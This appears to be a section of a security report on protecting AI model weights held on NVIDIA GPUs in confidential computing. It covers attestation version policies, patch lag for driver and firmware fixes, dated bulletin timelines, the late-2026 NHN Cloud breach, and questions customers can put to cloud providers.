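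Whether to require an exact version or a minimum one depends on who controls the component. The company builds the virtual machine's image, so it can approve exact images and know in advance when they will change. The operator installs the VBIOS, so a minimum version is more practical for that component. The policy above uses both approaches in this way.

NVIDIA's advice is closer to requiring exact versions for everything. NVIDIA tells customers to check that a new firmware or driver version is supported, and to update their reference values, before they release production keys to a system running it. This is sensible for planned updates, but it could delay an urgent fix unless the customer can test it quickly.

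### Immediate cut-off or grace period?

When NVIDIA publishes a fix, the company that owns the weights can refuse unpatched machines at once or give the operator a few days or weeks to install it. Refusing them at once may stop the service, especially if the fix is in the VBIOS and the operator has not installed it anywhere. A grace period keeps the service running but leaves the weights exposed to a flaw that attackers now know about.

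A grace period is reasonable only for flaws that an attacker can't trigger from the host or the GPU. The policy should include the exception's end date, so that nobody has to remember to remove the exception.

If a virtual machine already has the key, a stricter rule has no effect on it until the company shuts the machine down or makes it attest again. If the machine then fails attestation, the key server can refuse to send it anything more.

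### False alarms from repaired memory

A strict policy will sometimes refuse a GPU that has no security problem. The best-documented case involves the H100's HBM3 memory. NVIDIA can repair some Hopper models, instead of replacing them, by programming fuses inside the chip to permanently turn off a faulty memory channel. This changes the hardware measurements.

NVIDIA explains in an advisory that drivers before 550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate. A repaired GPU running one of these drivers fails attestation with the same kind of error that tampering could cause. The advisory names five affected drivers: 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. Installing 550.127.05 or later fixes the problem.

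A dishonest operator could also use the advisory as an excuse when a GPU fails attestation, by blaming a memory repair and asking the company to ignore the mismatch. The company should instead update the driver and run attestation again, after which a repaired GPU should pass. If it still fails, the repair is not the explanation, and NVIDIA advises customers to stop using a system that keeps failing in production mode with supported versions.

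The company should never turn off the measurement comparison to get a repaired GPU working, because that would hide real tampering on every GPU the policy covers. An affected customer can instead solve the problem by installing a driver that it should have anyway.

### Whether to replace secrets released before the fix

A machine may have leaked secrets before it was patched. Attestation can't show whether it did, so the company has to decide from the nature of the flaw whether a leak was plausible.

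Passwords, access tokens and the private keys that identify a server are worth replacing if the flaw could have exposed them. Replacing them usually takes little effort, and an attacker could otherwise keep using them. The company should first confirm through attestation that the fix is running, since otherwise it might send the new secrets to a vulnerable machine.

Replacing the key that encrypts the model weights helps less. If an attacker copied the decrypted weights, a new key won't protect them. If the attacker took only the old key, the company can re-encrypt the weights with a new key and delete the old files, but the operator may have kept a copy of those files, which the old key still decrypts. A new key does protect later versions of the model, so the company should use a different key for each version.

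NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* for virtual machines lets the model's provider decide when to retire old keys. A reasonable rule would be to replace every secret a machine held if the host could have used the flaw to read the machine's memory. Replacing them is unnecessary if the flaw could only crash the machine.

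## How quickly cloud fleets received the fixes

Very little is public about how quickly cloud companies install NVIDIA's fixes. NVIDIA dates its drivers and bulletins, and some computer makers and Linux distributors date their own updates. But there appears to be no public data on when Azure, Google Cloud, AWS or any other provider finished updating the GPU machines it rents out.

The available dates show that NVIDIA sometimes releases a fixed driver weeks before it describes the flaws, and that the companies between NVIDIA and the customer can delay the fix by anywhere from a day to almost two months. Because other dates are missing, outsiders can't tell whether a faster update would have prevented the breach at NHN Cloud in late 2026.

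### Four stages of delay

A fix normally goes through four stages before it protects a model in confidential mode.

| Stage | Begins when | Ends when | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Someone reports the flaw privately | NVIDIA publishes the bulletin | NVIDIA |
| Confidential-mode support | NVIDIA publishes the bulletin | NVIDIA supports a fixed version in confidential mode | NVIDIA |
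| Packaging | A fixed version exists | A package or machine image contains it | The server maker, Linux distributor or cloud provider |
| Installation | The package or image is available | The machines in use run it | The customer for the guest driver and GSP firmware; the provider for the VBIOS, host software and management controllers |

Patch lag is the time between when a fix is published and when it is installed on the machines in use, so it does not include the disclosure stage. Customers are also exposed during that stage, but fewer attackers are likely to know about the flaw then.

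A customer that builds its own virtual machine can download the driver from NVIDIA and skip the packaging stage, but it can't do this with the VBIOS. If the customer rents a finished service, such as a hosted model, the provider usually controls the guest driver too.

Patch lag also depends on the day the count starts. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2026), driver 580.159.03 came out on 28 April 2026. On 19 May, NVIDIA published its bulletin on the flaws the driver fixes. A company that installed the driver on 2 June could truthfully report a patch lag of either 35 or 14 days. Two providers' figures are therefore comparable only if both count from the same date.

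### How long NVIDIA knows about a flaw before the bulletin

NVIDIA's bulletins don't normally say when someone reported a flaw, so outsiders can't measure the disclosure stage.

The reservation date in a CVE record is a misleading substitute. The records that accompany BSI's *Nvidia Treiber* (2025), an advisory from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, show that NVIDIA reserved CVE-2025-23276 on 14 January 2025, 191 days before the July bulletin. But NVIDIA reserved CVE-2025-23290 within a second of it, and the two flaws are unrelated, as one is in the Windows installer and the other is in the vGPU manager. NVIDIA evidently reserves numbers in blocks and assigns them to flaws later.

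Researchers sometimes publish the date they reported a flaw. The GPUBreach team reported the driver's unchecked values in November 2025, and GPUThor's success suggests that the weakness may have remained for much of the next nine months. This is a single case, and NVIDIA seems to have treated the weakness as a Rowhammer problem, so the case may not be typical.

### Fixed drivers come out before the bulletins

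NVIDIA released fixed drivers before at least two recent security bulletins. NVIDIA's *Version 580.95.05(Linux)/581.42(Windows)* (2025) dates that driver to 1 October 2025, and heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* lists it among the fixed versions, apparently for the bulletin published eight days later, on 9 October. The gap was 21 days for the May 2026 bulletin, as NVIDIA had released fixed drivers, including one for the R595 branch, on 28 April (NVIDIA, 2026).

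This order helps operators who routinely install every new driver, because they have the fix before most attackers know there was a flaw. Operators who wait for a bulletin before updating are worse off, because attackers can study the changes in the meantime. Even so, NVIDIA's gaps are far shorter than AMD's.

A customer should therefore treat a new driver release as a possible security update even if NVIDIA has not yet published anything about its security.

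### Dates for four bulletins

The table shows what is known about four of NVIDIA's driver bulletins. The numbers in brackets are days before or after the bulletin.

| Event | July 2025 | October 2025 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA releases a fixed Linux driver | Not established | 1 October (8 before) | 28 April (21 before) | Not established |
| NVIDIA publishes the bulletin | 24 July | 9 October | 19 May | 30 September |
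| CVE records appear | 2 August (9 after) | Not established | 26 May (7 after) | Not established |
| Computer makers and SUSE follow | Dell 25 July (1 after), Lenovo 13 August (20 after), SUSE 3 September (41 after) | Not established | One Dell PC driver on 14 May (5 before) | Not established |
| A fixed driver works in confidential mode | Probably August 2025 | By March 2026 | Not established | Not established |
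| Azure, Google Cloud or AWS offers a fixed image | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| A provider finishes updating its fleet | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The October 2025 bulletin date comes from *2025 Bulletins*, the unofficial copy. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among research institutions, numbered its notice about the May flaws "2026-05-18", a day before the date on NVIDIA's bulletin. Time zones or OSG's numbering method could explain the gap, so a difference of a day or two in this table means little.

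The September 2026 column has the most gaps, although that bulletin listed the most flaws. HardverFokusz.hu gives no release date for the fixed Linux driver it names, and no fixed version for R580, the branch that NVIDIA's confidential-mode documentation uses most. A customer who waited for the patched drivers of 7 December would have been exposed for 68 days after the September bulletin.

An assessor can look for the missing dates on which a cloud provider applied the fixes in its security bulletins, the release notes for its machine images, and its documentation for confidential GPU machines. The image notes are likely to be the most precise, because they tend to list driver versions, but they won't cover the VBIOS, which is not part of the image.

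### When confidential mode got the fixes

A fixed driver is of little use to a confidential-computing customer until NVIDIA supports it in that mode. The R580 release notes of August 2025 specify driver 580.65.06. Public records list only the R535, R570 and R575 branches as affected by the July 2025 flaws, so this driver appears unaffected. A customer who moved to R580 that August therefore probably had the July fixes within 8 to 38 days of the bulletin.

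The October fixes may have taken longer to reach confidential mode, but there is less evidence. Customers who kept to the August notes stayed vulnerable, because driver 580.65.06 is older than the fixed version, 580.95.05. Lenovo's server paper of March 2026 lists a newer driver, 580.105.08, as tested in confidential mode, so NVIDIA took at most about five months to support a fixed driver. It may have taken only a few days, because Lenovo could have tested the driver long after NVIDIA first supported it.

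NVIDIA could settle this by publishing the date it added each driver to its compatibility matrix. The signing date of each driver's reference manifest would also help, since attestation fails without the manifest.

### What computer makers and Linux distributors add

BSI links to each company's response to the July 2025 bulletin. Dell published its advisory one day after the bulletin and Lenovo after 20 days. SUSE released its first update after 41 days and two more after 55. A customer whose virtual machine gets its driver from SUSE's packages may have waited about six weeks or longer for a fix that was already on NVIDIA's website.

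These figures are weak evidence about GPU servers. Dell's advisory covers PCs, and BSI's record describes the affected Lenovo products only as "Lenovo Computer". Server makers test different hardware and also have to package firmware, so they could be slower.

An advisory can also come out before the fix is ready. Dell's advisory of 25 July gives 4 September, 41 days later, as the release date for the fixed driver on one desktop model, the Alienware Area-51. Owners had to wait until then or get the driver from NVIDIA. By contrast, Dell's *DSA-2026-169* (2026) lists a fixed driver for an Alienware laptop that came out on 14 May 2026, five days before NVIDIA's bulletin.

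Companies that learn about flaws from a national database may start patching even later. secualive.jp's *NVIDIAのgpu display driverにおける認証の欠如に関する脆弱性* (2026) copies an entry from Japan's vulnerability database for one of the May 2026 flaws. The entry's registration date is 12 June, 24 days after the bulletin and 45 days after NVIDIA released the fixed driver.

Publishing a new cloud image, like publishing an advisory, does not update machines that are already running. Customers who start a machine from the new image get the new driver, but existing machines keep the old one until someone rebuilds or updates them. The date of an image is therefore the earliest day its users could have had the fix, and some may never install it.

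### How many machines have the fix?

The best public data on a group of real GPU servers is one customer's inventory, which isn't from a cloud. *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a forum post about servers at a financial company, lists each one with its driver version. The post appeared between the May 2026 bulletin and late August.

| Servers | GPUs in each | Driver | Has the May 2026 fixes? |
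|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × A100 | 580.173.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 8 × A100 | 535.261.03 | No |
| 1 | 4 × L40S | 535.129.03 | No |
| 1 | 4 × L40S | 580.173.02 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 × H100 NVL | 575.57.08 | No fix listed for this branch |
| 3 | 1 × L4 | 580.65.06 | No |
| 1 | 8 × H100 | 580.173.02 | Yes |

Only 3 of the 11 servers, with 20 of the 55 GPUs, had a driver new enough to include the fixes. One of the two H100 servers was up to date. The other ran R575, a driver branch for which NVIDIA's May bulletin lists no fixed version, so its owner would have to switch branches. Asking a provider whether it has installed the fix is therefore not very informative, because it may have done so on only some of its machines.

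The network has no outside connection, so every update needs an offline transfer and formal approval. A cloud provider with automatic tools should be much faster, but it has thousands of servers and can't restart them without disturbing its customers. The inventory is too small and too unusual to show whether the faster tools or the difficulty of restarting matters more.

Someone outside the provider could estimate how much of a cloud fleet has been updated by renting a few dozen machines and reading the VBIOS version in their attestation reports. If a tenth of the fleet still had the old VBIOS, the chance that 30 randomly chosen machines would all have the new one is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Finding the new version on all 30 would therefore be fairly good evidence that the provider had updated at least nine tenths of its fleet.

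The survey would choose machines at random, but only from those available to rent. A provider can update a server most easily between customers, so these machines are probably more up to date than the ones in long-term use, and the survey would make the provider look better than it is. The results would also have to come from several regions and GPU models to mean much.

NVIDIA is in a better position to do this. Its attestation service receives the driver and VBIOS versions of the machines it checks, and its manifest server gets a request for each version that a local verifier looks up. NVIDIA could publish the share of machines on each version every month without naming customers or providers. The figures would cover only attested machines, but those are the ones that matter for confidential mode.

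### The breach at NHN Cloud

NHN Cloud is the cloud division of the South Korean internet company NHN. It has more than 7,200 customers, including the Bank of Korea, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of a report by the security news site BleepingComputer. The intruders broke into the company's data centre in Gwangju. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) describes the site as part of the government's AI programme, with around 200 institutions and companies as clients.

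NHN Cloud recorded the first intrusion attempt at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November 2026. It confirmed the breach on 5 December, according to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*, and published a notice the next day. In the notice, it said an outsider had used flaws in some NVIDIA GPU drivers to break into its systems and had installed malware.

NHN Cloud then blocked the attacker's addresses, isolated the machines used in the attack and applied security patches. It also shut off the programming interface of a compromised management tool and revoked access rights it believed had leaked. The company reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency and began notifying affected customers individually, as 段 (2026) also reports in *英伟达，直线跳水！其GPU被曝重大安全漏洞*. It restored access to its programming interfaces in all regions on the morning of 7 December.

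The table separates what the company has confirmed from what was still unknown on 8 December.

| Subject | Confirmed by NHN Cloud | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Flaws in some NVIDIA GPU drivers gave the attacker access to a container | The CVE numbers, the driver versions and the privileges the attack needed |
| Spread | Malware was on at least one hypervisor | How the attacker got there from the container |
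| Customers' machines | Some virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside systems | How many customers this affected, and what the traffic contained |
| Stolen data | The company had not found a leak of personal information | Whether other data left, such as model weights |
| Timing | The first known attempt was on 29 November | When the attacker succeeded |
| Patches | The company applied some after the breach | Which ones, and whether the machines were out of date before it |
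| Confidential mode | Nothing | Whether the site offered it, and whether any affected customer used it |

All the news reports are based on the same notice, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it. Where they differ, the more cautious version is safer. For example, according to the headline of *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (Fadilpašić, 2026), the company said no data was stolen. Other reports say only that it had not confirmed a leak of personal information, which doesn't cover any other data a customer might keep on a GPU server. By contrast, Faisal writes that the content of services on the affected machines "had been exposed".

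Accounts also differ on how the hackers reached the hypervisor. 钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞* relays a Chinese state television report that the hackers used the driver flaws to enter it. KBY Technologies notes that the notice does not explain the step from the container to the hypervisor. A driver flaw could explain both steps, because containers on one machine share its kernel and the GPU driver runs partly in that kernel. But the hackers could also have used the compromised management tool or stolen login details for the second step.

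Two days before its notice, NHN Cloud said attackers were flooding its Pyeongchon region with traffic. The company hasn't linked that attack to the breach.

### Would faster patching have prevented it?

The headline of Spider's Web's *Wielki włam hakerów do państwowego centrum. Tak się kończy brak aktualizacji sterowników* (2026) blames the breach on missing driver updates, and the summary blames laziness. This may be right, but none of the facts NHN Cloud has published supports it yet.

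At least three explanations fit the breach. NHN Cloud may have been slow to install a fix that NVIDIA had already published. It may have installed the fix but not yet restarted the machines or reloaded the driver. Or the attacker may have used a flaw that had no fix.

The dates don't show which flaw, if any, the attacker used. The first attempt came 60 days after the September 2026 bulletin, and ThreatRoundup names five high-severity flaws from that bulletin as examples of what an attacker might have used. The attempt also came eight days before NVIDIA's bulletin on CVE-2026-65152, the flaw that Schock describes. No public evidence connects the breach to any of these flaws.

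NHN Cloud applied patches before 6 December, which suggests that some fix was available by then. But a company that has just found an intruder would probably install every update it has, including ones unrelated to the break-in. The CVE number and driver version would usually be enough to determine whether the patches were related, and the company should know both.

### What confidential mode could have protected

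NHN Cloud added NVIDIA's B300 GPUs to the Gwangju site in August 2026, according to Faisal, and these GPUs have a confidential mode. No report says whether anyone there had turned it on. The comparison below is therefore inferred from the design, for a customer with a whole GPU and a confidential virtual machine on a server like the ones the attacker reached.

| Where the attacker is | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine |
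|---|---|---|
| In the hypervisor | Can read the machine's memory and the data on its GPU | Should see only encrypted data, but can stop the machine |
| In another customer's container on the host | Can read the machine's data after taking over the host | Should see only encrypted data, even after taking over the host |
| In a container inside the customer's own machine | Can use a driver flaw to read everything in the machine | The same |
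| In a management tool that can log in to the machine | Can log in and copy the data | The same |

If the design worked, the weights would have stayed secret from the malware on the hypervisor. After the breach, the customer could also have used attestation to check that its next machine started with an approved image and genuine GPU firmware.

Confidential mode would not have protected a customer's unencrypted data on the provider's storage or network, and customers who shared a GPU could not have used it. It is still unclear whether an attacker in the hypervisor could corrupt the guest driver with false messages.

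Malware in the hypervisor can change an ordinary virtual machine's memory and make the machine contact anyone, but it should not be able to do this to a confidential one. If a confidential machine had made such outside connections, its owner should have suspected that the attacker had got inside and should have replaced every secret the machine held.

NHN Cloud published two addresses for customers to look for in their network logs from 29 November onwards. KBY Technologies points out that a match is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove theft, and that the attacker may have used other addresses, so a clean log doesn't rule theft out.

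### Why operators wait

Operators have good reasons not to install a fix on the day it comes out, most commonly that updates interrupt work. OSG warns its members that some driver updates may require restarting GPU jobs or rebooting. A service that answers questions can update one server at a time while the others keep running, but a large training run usually needs all its GPUs at once, so updating any of them stops the whole run.

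A planned stop often costs less than it sounds. If a run on 1,024 GPUs stops just after saving its progress and takes 45 minutes to restart, it wastes 768 GPU-hours, or about $2,300 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. If the weights are worth $100 million to the company, the stop is worth its cost when it reduces the chance of theft by more than about 1 in 43,000. An unplanned stop costs more because the run also loses the work done since it last saved.

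A cloud provider loses rental income and annoys customers whenever it restarts servers to install a fix, while the customer bears most of the loss if model weights are stolen. Compensation shifts some of that loss to the provider, and NHN Cloud has opened a channel for claims. A contract that fixes the compensation in advance would probably speed up patching more, because the provider would know how much a delay might cost.

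Compatibility tests also take time, and confidential mode has more parts to test than an ordinary server. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes specify versions for the driver, VBIOS, host Linux kernel, guest operating system and attestation software. Skipping the tests is risky. Operators who installed Hopper firmware package 1.6.0, for example, may have had GPUs disappear from their servers.

Firmware updates take even longer to roll out, because a new VBIOS requires a GPU reset. The same release added support for several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU. If the operator has to restart the whole server to install a firmware package, it may have to move or interrupt as many as eight customers, and any one of them can delay the update for the others.

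Some customers also delay the fixes themselves by keeping a machine running for months. In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, a long-running machine can also exhaust a counter used for encryption, after which transfers fail and the application crashes. Restarting the virtual machine prevents this and gives customers a convenient time to load an image with a newer driver.

These reasons justify a delay of days or a few weeks for most driver flaws, and OSG sensibly gives priority to shared GPU systems, machines with many users and machines that run untrusted code. The reasons for delay are much weaker when the host can exploit a firmware flaw to read data. An operator who can't restart the machines in time can still warn customers, who can then stop sending their weights.

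### What to ask a provider

KBY Technologies advises customers who rent GPUs to ask in writing how the provider isolates them from the driver and how quickly it installs driver fixes. Those are good questions, but a provider could answer both with a policy. A customer with valuable weights should ask for versions and dates:

1. Which VBIOS, firmware package and host driver versions are in use in each region, and on what share of the GPUs?
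2. For the bulletins of May, September and December 2026, when did the first machine have the fix, when did half of them, and when did 95 per cent?
3. Which components does the provider update, and which does it expect the customer to update?
4. Does the provider count a fix as installed when the file is on the disk, or when the machine has restarted and is running it?
5. What happens if a customer never stops its machine? Is there a date after which the provider restarts it anyway?
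6. Do customers with shared GPUs, or containers that run directly on the host, use the same servers as confidential machines?
7. Can any of the provider's tools or staff log in to the customer's virtual machine?
8. How soon will the provider report a serious flaw that it has not yet fixed?
9. After a breach, will it disclose the CVE number, the versions in use at the time and the dates on which the affected machines received their updates?

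The customer can check some of the answers. Attestation reports from its own machines contain the VBIOS version, and a minimum-version policy can reject machines with older versions. Comparing a few dated reports from each region with the provider's figures will also show whether those figures are plausible.

The customer can't check the host driver, the management controllers or the machines that other customers use. For these it needs an auditor's report or a contract that obliges the provider to give the patch dates. Question 2 is the hardest to answer without proper records, so a provider that answers it in detail probably has the tools to patch quickly. If a provider refuses to answer, the customer should plan as if the fixes arrive late, although the provider may only have a policy against sharing such figures.
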